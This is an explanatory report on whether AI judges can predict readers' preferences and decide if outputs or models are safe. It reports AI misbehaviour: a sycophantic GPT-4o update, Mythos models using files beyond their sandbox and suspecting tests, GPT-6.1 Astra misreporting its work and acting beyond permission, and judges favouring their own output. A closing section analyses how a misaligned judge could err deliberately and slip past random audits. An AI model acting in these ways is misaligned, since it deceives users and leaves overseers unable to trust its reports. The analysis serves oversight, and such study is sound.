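Writing quality, tone and helpfulness are judged by how readers respond. A joke fails if nobody laughs, for example, whereas a factual claim is true or false whatever readers think of it. An AI evaluator's verdict on these qualities is therefore a prediction of what people prefer, and it should be checked against their actual preferences. That requires first deciding whose preferences count.

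### Which readers?

Professional writers and ordinary readers can prefer opposite things. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, almost all from leading American creative-writing programmes, and three AI models write short passages in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Judges compared a human passage with an AI one without knowing which was which. When the models had only a prompt, the 28 writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases, while 131 readers without their training consistently preferred the AI's. The untrained readers praised flow and clarity, while the writers looked at voice, characters' inner lives and devices such as imagery.

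The writers' preference also depended on how the researchers had prepared the AI. When the researchers gave it extra training on each author's complete works, the writers preferred the AI passage in 62% of cases.

People within one group also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can predict their judgments. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, measured this disagreement among 28 trained writers and among 516 general readers. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts choose between the two research reports in each of 5,651 pairs. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked five experts to compare ten pairs of AI-written reports on research ideas. *RAVEL* (2026) hired 36 people with writing expertise and had two of them score each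 AI text.

| Readers | Task | How often two agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| General readers (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | Choose the better-written passage | about 54% | 0.08 |
| Experts (*The Alien Space of Science*) | Choose the better report | 58% | about 0.16 |
| Trained writers (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | Choose the better-written passage | about 70% | 0.41 |
| Experts (*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*) | Choose the better report | 71.4% | 0.43 |
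| Writing experts (*RAVEL*) | Score each text | | 0.71 |

The figures marked "about" assume that chance agreement is 50%. The last row is probably higher because the texts differed more plainly in quality.

The ceiling for an AI judge is somewhat higher than the rate at which two people agree, though researchers often treat the two as equal. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*, for example, uses the 71.4% agreement between two experts as the ceiling. All three of its experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so a judge that always sided with the majority would have matched about 86% of the individual votes. Some of those splits would have gone the other way with three different experts, so the best possible judge would match an expert between 71% and 86% of the time. The paper's trained model reached 65.7%.

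An AI judge that follows the majority can also hide a legitimate minority view. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared AI marks for Thai bar-exam essays with those of three examiners. Where two examiners disagreed with the third, 22 of 26 AI judges sided with the two, and only one gave marks close to the third's. A panel of those judges would look nearly unanimous on a question the examiners hadn't settled.

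### How well AI judges predict readers

In everyday chat, AI judges have agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other since GPT-4 did so on MT-Bench in 2023. They also rate the tone of single sentences well. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had 10 to 15 people rate each of about 1,000 AI-written sentences from 1 to 7 for sentiment or toxicity. Across 240 combinations of model, prompt and scale, the judges' average ratings differed from people's by 0.11 points. Toxicity was harder to rate, and people also agreed less about it. A scale from −3 to 3 made the judges overrate toxicity by 0.31 points on average.

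Rating a sentence as hostile is much easier than predicting whether a conversation will hold someone's interest. Bavaresco and colleagues found that every model they compared was weak at predicting how engaging people would find a text. On one set of conversations, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.26 with people's combined ratings, compared with 0.56 for a single person's.

Creative writing is even harder for AI to judge. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested AI judges on 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts in English and Chinese, from poems to product descriptions, where random guessing would score 50%. Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional effect. The researchers removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors and kept only pairs where at least two of three annotators preferred the same text.

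| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 61.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro (ByteDance) | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a small model trained as a judge | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The 14 general-purpose models averaged 53.9%. The small trained judge's result is encouraging, but two others of the same type scored only 56.8% and 62.5% in English. Scores also varied widely by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people on 80% of pairs of English poems and 35% of pairs of scripts, though some of that difference is due to chance because there were only a few dozen pairs of each.

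Two other 2025 benchmarks gave different results for general-purpose judges. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) combined five sets of writing preferences and found that leading models performed close to chance. The paper's own judge, trained on professionals' edits, agreed with experts 66% of the time. *LitBench* (2025) found that the strongest off-the-shelf models came close to specially trained ones at judging stories. It measured quality by Reddit upvotes, which reflect a different audience and may also depend on when a story was posted.

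Some of AI evaluators' weaknesses are in judging the qualities readers care about most. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, asked 115 people and one AI judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, to rate 100 human and 100 AI stories on eleven qualities. For the human stories, the correlation between the judge's scores and the readers' was 0.31 for richness of detail, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge is an old model, and with only about two readers per story, the readers' averages are noisy, which would lower any judge's correlations. But noise alone would not explain why the correlation was so much higher for detail than for surprise.

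*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) found that AI judges' novelty scores helped predict the preferences of both experts and crowd workers. Their scores for whether expressions worked in context predicted only the crowd workers' preferences.

### Length, position, confidence and style

AI judges also make predictable mistakes, and some are easier to correct than others.

AI judges tend to favor longer answers. A team can measure this bias by padding an answer with sentences that add nothing and counting how often the verdict improves, or by checking whether the longer answer wins more often with the judge than with readers. In Tutone and colleagues' study, the judge's creativity scores tracked richness of detail most closely, while readers' scores tracked novelty, originality and surprise.

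One correction is to compare answers of similar length, and another is to estimate statistically how the judge would have chosen if the lengths had been equal. Both also discount answers that are longer because they cover more. A simpler step is to ask the judge about padding separately, because Bavaresco and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best when rating qualities such as verbosity.

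Position bias is the easiest bias to measure. The team shows the judge each pair in both orders and counts how often it picks the same position. The small Qwen model that favoured one position 69% of the time must have picked the same position in both orders on at least 38% of pairs, because a judge that always chose the same answer would pick each position exactly half the time. Counting these pairs as ties removes the bias, but running both orders doubles the number of judgments, and this judge would give no verdict on more than a third of the pairs.

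A team can measure the effect of confident phrasing by giving an AI judge two versions of the same answer, such as "This rash clears up within a week" and "I think this rash clears up within a week". If the judge scores the first higher, it is rewarding the tone. Comparing its scores with human ratings may not reveal this, since a confident tone sways people too. A better check is whether the answer is right and its confidence justified. If rashes of this kind often last a month, the hedged version is better.

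AI judges also prefer AI writing. Some of this is self-preference, or favoring their own output, but in Tutone and colleagues' study, Llama gave every AI story a perfect score for creativity even though it had written none of them. Readers rated the AI and human stories about equally, at 3.27 and 3.16. Nobody had told Llama who wrote each story, so hiding the author's name doesn't remove the preference.

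Newer models show the same preference. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol write sections of real academic papers, then used both models to judge the results against the published originals. The judges preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged, so using a judge from another company does not remove the preference.

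The researchers then revised the judges' rubrics automatically until they favoured high-quality human sections, and on new papers the human versions scored higher. This is promising, but it assumes that the published section was better, and the revised rubrics might reward human style instead of quality. If so, they would fail against an AI trained to write like a particular author. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, AI-text detectors caught 97% of passages from models that were only prompted, but only 3% of those from models trained on an author's books.

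### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the weight of each affects how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

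Before release, the company ran its usual checks:

- Automated tests on fixed sets of questions, covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good.
- A small number of users tried the update, and the results suggested that they liked it.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

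OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the model because the numbers were good, despite a vague unease about it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the sycophancy was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

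OpenAI doesn't say which of its automated tests used AI graders, so the lesson for them is indirect. But any evaluator, human or AI, can miss a fault it wasn't asked to look for. Once someone has identified the fault, an AI judge can help test for it, for instance by checking whether a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

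The user ratings measured immediate approval, which can differ from whether a reply helped. If someone writes that they are resigning tonight after a row with their manager, they may give a thumbs-up to a reply that cheers them on but not to one that asks about their savings. A month later, they might be more grateful for the second. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. A judge that predicted thumbs-up ratings perfectly would therefore have approved the update. The post also says that one default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

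OpenAI's expert testers were right to be uneasy about the update, but the case for trusting such testers is weaker than it looks in hindsight. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over them. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that models often feel odd and that it is hard to pin down what is wrong with them. Nobody has published how often such testers object to updates that turn out fine. OpenAI could have investigated their unease by asking for examples and turning those into a test before release. It now says it will block a launch over qualitative signals even when the numbers look good.

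### Could a better model predict readers well enough?

The best argument for delegating more is that an AI judge can predict a group's judgment better than a typical member does. In *The Alien Space of Science*, the AI judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The AI judge also matched the five experts' majority on 8 of the 10 pairs. Ten pairs are too few to prove much, but the result is plausible because a judge that has learned the common view avoids each expert's quirks.

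Better prompts alone may not be enough for an AI judge to predict what readers prefer. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million real judgments, including upvotes, prizes and editors' decisions, on 2.8 million texts. They searched automatically for criteria that predicted these judgments and turned each into a program or a question for an AI judge. They then compared the predictions with those of a model trained directly on the texts and judgments. Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, law and journalism, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The rest could be learned from examples of what people chose, so a team that wants to predict readers' preferences should train its judge on those choices, or at least test it on them.

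Prompts may be unable to convey some qualities, even to much larger models. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one model labelled texts for a concept and a second model tried to work out the concept from the labels. The experiment was repeated with models of different sizes for 1,200 concepts, and the trend was projected to larger models. Some concepts, such as a joke that ends with a surprise, passed easily from one model to the other. For others, such as "comic voice", the transfer seemed likely to plateau as models grew, though people agreed moderately or well on 76% of these harder concepts. New training methods could break the projected plateau, and the agreement among people suggests there is something for a model to learn.

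Even an excellent predictor has two weaknesses. It learns from what readers liked before, so it is least reliable on work that breaks with the past, which is what an editor looking for new voices needs. Its predictions also become less accurate once writers or models optimize for them. For example, a twist that surprised readers in the training data stops surprising them when every story has it.

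A developer could keep testing the judge against new readers, which would catch both problems, but the readers would still be setting the standard. That may be enough for a shopping site's product descriptions. It doesn't settle whether a prediction could ever replace a person's own response.

### What to hand over and what to show to readers

AI evaluators can take over checks against written requirements. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) tested how well judges ranked texts by whether they met detailed instructions. On its correlation measure, a general-purpose Qwen model scored 93.6, a small model trained for the task 94.6 and human annotators 95.7. AI evaluators can also check grammar, format and adherence to a house style guide, and an ordinary program can handle some of these checks, such as word limits and banned phrases.

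An AI judge can also compare two versions of a chatbot over many pairs of answers, even if it is often wrong about single pairs, as long as its errors don't favor one version. Suppose readers prefer version A to version B in 60% of pairs, and the judge agrees with them 65% of the time, whichever version they prefer. It will choose A in 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 53% of pairs, and 2,000 pairs are enough to distinguish that from an even split. But if the judge also picks B for its chattier style in one pair in ten, whatever the content, A's share drops to about 48% and B looks better. More pairs would only make this wrong result look more certain, so the team should first compare the judge with real readers on a few hundred pairs.

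| Question | Who should judge |
|---|---|
| Is it grammatical and in the right format? | A program or an AI evaluator |
| Does it follow the brief and the style guide? | An AI evaluator, with an audit sample |
| Does this sentence sound hostile? | An AI evaluator, with people for borderline cases |
| Which version do most users prefer? | An AI evaluator, once the team has checked it against those users |
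| Is the story original, funny or moving? | Readers of the kind it is meant for |
| Does a new model's personality suit the people who use it? | Experienced testers who can delay the release, and users over weeks |
| Did the reply comfort someone? | The person who received it |

An AI evaluator can check that a reply to a grieving user gets the dead person's name right, doesn't rush into practical advice and mentions a helpline if the user seems to be at risk. A reply can pass all these checks and still feel cold. A developer can learn whether it helped by asking people who agreed to take part, preferably some days later, because a thumbs-up at the time may only mean that the reply was agreeable.

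## Can AI evaluators decide whether an output or a model is safe?

People use the word "safe" for three different verdicts, and AI evaluators are much better at some of them than at others.

| Verdict | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Does this output break a written policy? | The policy bans instructions for making explosives, and a reply contains some | The policy and the reply |
| Is this output safe in its context? | "Take two ibuprofen with food" is ordinary advice for most adults but dangerous for someone with kidney failure | Who is asking, where, and what for |
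| Is this model safe to release? | A company has a new model ready and must decide whether to sell it | Test results, a forecast of how people will use it, and a view of how much risk is acceptable |

AI evaluators can decide most policy questions about overt harm. They are much less consistent on questions that depend on context, and people should decide whether to release a model.

### Does the output break a written policy?

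AI judges do best when they only have to compare an output with a written standard. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a summary of the unsafe answer expected for each question and asked whether a model's reply matched it. On 100 replies, Claude's agreement with two human annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.92 and 0.90, and the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.94. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether replies gave usable help with a harmful request. Claude's kappa with a human annotator was 0.86 on 185 replies.

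Older models can judge the safety of outputs too. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models as judges on 534 items, most of them replies that might contain harmful, illegal or private material. GPT-4o and several open models agreed closely with the human labels. One person wrote all the labels, so the result depends on that person's reading of the criteria.

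A safety judge has to read dangerous text, which some models refuse to do or are blocked from doing. Biskupski and Kleber dropped three OpenAI models because content filters blocked the items. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Claude returned an empty label for 5% of 6,920 replies, and the researchers counted these as not matching the unsafe answer. If Claude left the most dangerous replies blank, counting them this way made the tested models look safer than they were. A team should send blank verdicts to a person for review.

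Newer AI judges don't always match human labels more closely. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared several judges with people on 200 replies. The small, old GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 93% of them, and Anthropic's much newer Sonnet 5 on 82%. In 13 of its 14 errors, GPT-4o-mini passed a reply that people had called unsafe, so it is worse at catching unsafe replies than the 93% suggests. Sonnet 5 may have made more mistakes, or drawn the line between safe and unsafe differently from the researchers' rubric.

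*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges follow the policy they receive. The researchers gave 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, requests that professional annotators had labelled, then changed the policy. One new policy treated every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. A stricter one treated any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even a neutral question about where to find help. On a set of requests in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new policies, but they changed about 5%.

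Removing the policy barely changed the judges' accuracy, which suggests that they were mostly applying what they had learned in training. They could follow unfamiliar rules when those rules had nothing to do with safety. When Alloula and colleagues told the judges that only ball sports were unsafe, most sorted sports requests perfectly. But when asked to apply the same rule to requests that really were harmful, the Claude models and one of Cohere's models got 15% to 45% wrong. The judges also changed more than twice as many verdicts when the prompt asked them to sort requests into "1" and "2" without mentioning safety.

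An AI judge may apply the big AI developers' safety policy instead of its user's. A company with a similar policy will hardly notice, but the difference matters to a newspaper that needs accurate accounts of violence or a children's service with stricter rules. They can check for this by testing the judge only on items where the two policies differ, because a high score on other items doesn't show which policy it is applying. Some resistance to new definitions of "safe" is useful, though, since a judge that accepts any definition is also easier to mislead.

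AI evaluators already decide some policy questions with no person involved. Anthropic sells one model under two names. Mythos is for vetted users, and Fable, for everyone else, has AI classifiers that block risky requests about cybersecurity and biology. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), a blocked user gets an answer from an older Claude model. A false rejection therefore does fairly little harm. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks isn't enough to establish this, since a classifier that misses more risky requests also blocks fewer.

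### Is the output safe in its context?

Canada's National Research Council and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority tested how consistently AI judges decide whether a reply is safe. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, describe the study:

1. The researchers collected 356 prompts. Of these, 300 asked for advice or decisions in fields such as finance, hiring and visas, and 56 concerned overt harm such as violence and crime.
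2. GPT-4o-mini answered them all.
3. Google Translate put the prompts and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu.
4. Six AI judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply in each language, including whether it was safe, whether it refused, whether it was helpful and whether it gave enough warnings.

If a translation keeps the meaning, the verdict should stay the same. The table shows how consistently each judge answered "is it safe?" across the six languages.

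| Judge | Regulated advice: alpha | Regulated advice: same verdict | Violence and crime: alpha | Violence and crime: same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.58 | 80% | 0.76 | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 98% | 0.79 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 87% | 0.80 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.29 | 99% | 0.75 | 95% |
| Command A | 0.09 | 99% | 0.37 | 95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | none | 100% | 0.50 | 85% |

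A judge that calls almost everything safe can give the same verdict 99% of the time and still have an alpha near 0, because alpha corrects for agreement expected by chance. On regulated advice, alpha is undefined for GPT-4o-mini because the model gave the same verdict to every reply, all of which it had written itself.

The judges disagreed with each other even more. On regulated advice, the alpha among the six judges was slightly below 0 in every language, which is no better than chance. On violence and crime, it ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French. They agreed far more on whether a reply to a violent or criminal request was a refusal (0.89 to 0.93), because a refusal is visible in the text of the reply.

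Part of the disagreement was about policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the regulated advice unsafe on the grounds that an AI shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges mostly accepted it. The prompt didn't specify which view was right. A written rule on whether a chatbot may estimate someone's credit score would have made part of this a simpler policy question, but someone with the authority to set the rule would have to write it.

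The judges also missed omissions. Some replies gave a flat answer, such as a predicted credit score of 700 to 750, with no warning. The researchers examined Gemini's verdicts closely and found that it often failed to flag the missing warning. In one case, it rated the Hindi version of a reply unsafe because it lacked warnings, but rated the English version safe. A team could reduce this problem by asking the judge about each warning separately, for example, "Does the reply tell the person that a lender may reach a different figure?"

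The verdicts also changed when GPT-4o-mini reworded the replies, for instance by making them more formal or moving the conclusion to the end. Across these versions, Gemini's alpha on safety was 0.34 and Command A's was 0.08. In earlier stress tests by Dev and colleagues, judges were fairly steady on two sets of harmful material, though each set had only ten samples. On one set, they did worst when only the spacing and indentation changed.

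Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so their study measures consistency rather than accuracy. But when a judge gives opposite verdicts on two versions of the same text, one verdict must be wrong, unless the translation changed something that matters to the verdict.

The judges were also small or fairly old models, and stronger ones may do better. In *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests how well models identify where a cultural norm applies, GPT-5.5 labelled 200 replies as appropriate, evasive or harmful. Its kappa with the agreed human labels was 0.72, compared with 0.78 between the two human annotators. It did best on harmful replies (0.80) and worst on evasive ones (0.62). Claude Opus 4.7 judged the same replies and had a kappa of 0.68 with GPT-5.5. In the Canadian and Singaporean study, by contrast, the six judges barely agreed about cultural sensitivity. *ScopeBench* used newer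 judges and also gave them three defined labels, so either could explain the higher agreement. The benchmark doesn't show whether frontier judges would be steadier on financial or legal advice.

A judge can use context that fills a gap in its knowledge. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 requests with slang or events that the judges were unlikely to have seen in training, and explaining the unfamiliar terms improved the judges' average score by about 10%. Judges have more trouble with context that should overturn their first impression. The researchers cite a 2025 study in which common safety judges often rated requests as safe when they were unsafe for the user described to the judges.

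The evaluator may not receive the context. If it sees only one reply about fasting, it can't take into account that the user is 14 or asked yesterday how to hide weight loss from a parent. A developer can supply the earlier conversation, with due care for privacy, and have the evaluator pass doubtful cases to a person. For advice in medicine, law or finance, that person should be a specialist, who can recognise a missing warning.

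### Is the model safe to release?

A release verdict concerns everything a model might do, including things that nobody has tested. Developers now use AI models to run and grade many of the tests behind it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports an automated alignment assessment, which looks for signs that a model is misaligned. Tests of this kind, including those that people run with Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, usually have four steps:

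1. People write short descriptions of situations that might tempt a model to misbehave, such as a chance to hide its own mistake from its employer.
2. An AI model plays the user and the surroundings, including imaginary files and software, in a long conversation with the model under test.
3. An AI judge reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception or flattery.
4. People compare the average scores with those of earlier models and read the transcripts that scored worst.

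AI graders can read thousands of transcripts in the weeks before a release, which no team of people could do. People should still read a random sample of the transcripts that the graders passed.

Some tests need little judgment. For example, a program can log when a model uses files or passwords from outside its sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it. Before releasing Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most of the more than 1,800 scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used outside files or passwords in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 in June.

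The improvement is large, but Mythos 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. A better grader can't solve this problem, because the transcripts it grades may be unrepresentative. Evidence from outside the tests therefore matters too. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

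Even accurate scores have to be weighed against each other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in conversations about tracking people and influence operations. When it worked as an agent without the product's extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, but it also helped most often with legitimate security work. Anthropic released it with safeguards. An AI judge could have produced all of these scores and still been unable to say whether the combination was acceptable.

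OpenAI faced a similar choice in September 2026 and decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

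Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off between the model's improved persistence on hard tasks and its tendency to act without permission. Both qualities may come from the same training, since a model that gives up less easily may also be slower to stop and ask. A test suite can measure each of them, but people accountable for the result should decide how much unauthorised action to accept in exchange for persistence. OpenAI continued the line, and by 21 November it had published a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

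People make the final decisions about model safety. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as published in April 2025, a group of staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's policy at that time gave the final say to its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. Neither policy gave an AI model a part in the decision itself. However, human approval means less if the people deciding see only scores and summaries produced by AI models.

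Some of the evidence comes from a developer's own models judging themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to ratings by its own models. Such figures matter for safety because Anthropic's policy applies stricter requirements once AI speeds up its research beyond a set threshold.

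A release verdict can depend heavily on how the threshold is interpreted. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was not doubling the pace of the company's research. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had just put the speed-up at about 1.9 times, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 2.3. METR's figure was for a more advanced internal model, which weakens the objection. But the day after the release, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Its policy covers acceleration that the company observes or expects, and the release verdict relied on observed acceleration while the filing relied on expected acceleration.

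Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic doesn't say which test results would have changed its mind about several other dangers, including biological weapons, though he usually agrees with its verdicts. A judgment is poorly suited to delegation if nobody can state its threshold in advance, because an AI evaluator would have to invent the standard while applying it.

### What changes if the judge may be misaligned?

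Unlike a judge that is merely biased or careless, a misaligned judge might give a wrong verdict because the error serves its own goals. Nobody has shown that a deployed evaluator does this, but GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports of its own work are some reason to take the possibility seriously. A model with that fault would be an unreliable judge of other models and of itself.

There is better evidence that models favour AI output. AI judges prefer AI writing to human writing, and *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that a model judges the same action more leniently when the action appears to be its own. The effect was largest for incorrect code and harmful actions on a computer, where leniency does the most damage. The paper also cites research that attributes models' preference for their own writing to familiarity, because they score predictable text more highly and their own text is predictable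 to them. This bias doesn't require any intention to protect other AI systems, so it isn't evidence of one.

A developer can reduce the bias by hiding who produced an item and choosing a judge from another company. *Single Canonical Prompts* used Claude to judge models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, then checked a sample with GPT-4o. Using judges from different companies helps less if they make the same mistakes.

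Neither step is enough against a judge that errs on purpose, and a low error rate is weak protection too. Suppose an evaluator gives 10,000 verdicts and people audit 300 at random. If it makes 100 random mistakes, the audit has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If it makes one deliberate mistake, on the item most important to its goal, the chance is 3%, even though 99.99% of its verdicts are correct.

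Relying on an AI evaluator's safety verdict is most dangerous when the evaluator could gain from a wrong verdict, nobody could detect the error, and one error is enough to do serious harm. If any of these conditions is missing, ordinary checks work much better.

| Verdict | Could the judge gain? | Could the error stay hidden? | Is one error enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a proof correct? | Rarely | Not from a proof checker, but possibly for years in prose | Rarely, unless something critical relies on the result |
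| Is a code change acceptable? | Yes, if the code controls what AI systems can do | Yes, because tests miss many faults | Yes, in code that protects money, secrets or access |
| Is a text well written? | Very little from one verdict | Readers would notice a pattern | No |
| Is a model safe to release? | Yes, if the new model shares its goals | Yes, until the harm happens | Yes, if nobody can undo the release |

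For proofs, a proof checker is an easy safeguard against a misaligned judge, because the judge can't change the checker's result. A person still has to check the statement being proved.

Code varies the most in what a misaligned reviewer could gain by approving it. The reviewer gains nothing by approving a bad colour on a help page, but could gain a great deal by approving a change to the system that records what AI agents do. A team should therefore classify each file by what an attacker could do with it, as well as by how much harm an accidental bug would do. People should review any change to the permissions or monitoring of AI systems.

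When an AI judge's verdicts on style are used as a training reward, thousands of slightly skewed scores can push a new model in one direction, even if no single score is badly wrong. Developers can look for this skew by comparing the judge's choices with readers' choices across the whole set. This works because the influence has to be spread over many items.

Release verdicts can meet all three conditions. A judge might gain from approving a new model that shares its aims, though a misaligned judge may have no interest in approving a successor that would replace it. There is no answer key, and a dangerous tendency may appear only months later. Whether one error can do lasting harm depends on the release. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but a company can't recall a model whose files the public has already downloaded, or undo what a model did before anyone noticed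 the problem.

One objection is that people also gain from wrong release verdicts. A company that has spent heavily on a model wants to sell it, and Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic had a reason to keep Mythos 5.2 just below its research threshold. An AI judge with no stake in the sale might be less biased. This is a good reason to let AI evaluators look for problems and to publish what they find, but a weaker reason to let them approve a release. Regulators, courts and colleagues can question executives and examine their motives, while researchers can't yet reliably establish a model's goals.

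Outside testers address both conflicts of interest, since they don't profit from the sale and can choose their own graders. The UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's research, but said it was uncertain. The people who sign a release have to decide how to act on such uncertain judgments.

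## Can the facts in a verdict be separated from the values?

A team can separate facts from values when each factual question has a checkable answer and someone has written down how much that answer counts. OpenAI did something similar when people weighed GPT-6.1 Astra's test results and shelved the model. A common proposal would make this a general rule, with an AI evaluator answering the factual sub-questions in a verdict and people deciding how much each answer counts. Some evaluators already break evaluations into small steps, as this proposal requires.

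### A score whose weights people choose

In the simplest version, a program adds up the findings:

score = (weight 1 × finding 1) + (weight 2 × finding 2) + … + (weight n × finding n)

Each finding is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The AI supplies the findings and people supply the weights.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to do about three weeks of heartburn. Answer A explains which meals to avoid and which antacid to try. Answer B gives little advice for treating it at home but lists the warning signs, such as trouble swallowing, that mean the person should see a doctor. Two clinics that differ only in how much they value caution score both answers.

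| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Points at clinic 1 | Points at clinic 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The medical facts are correct | Met | Met | 5 | 5 |
| It gives practical steps to try at home | Met | Not met | 3 | 3 |
| It lists the warning signs | Not met | Met | 2 | 4 |
| **Total for A** | | | **8** | **8** |
| **Total for B** | | | **7** | **9** |

Answer A wins at the first clinic and B at the second, though the AI reported the same findings to both. The criterion that both answers meet doesn't affect the ranking. People only have to decide whether warning signs are worth more than practical steps, and they can debate that without checking any medical facts.

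### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, applies this division to 5,000 conversations about health. For each one, physicians wrote criteria for what a good reply should and shouldn't do, and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1 marks which criteria a reply meets, and a program adds up the points. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 48,562 criteria in HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation. The work on HealthBench took 262 physicians 11 months, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026).

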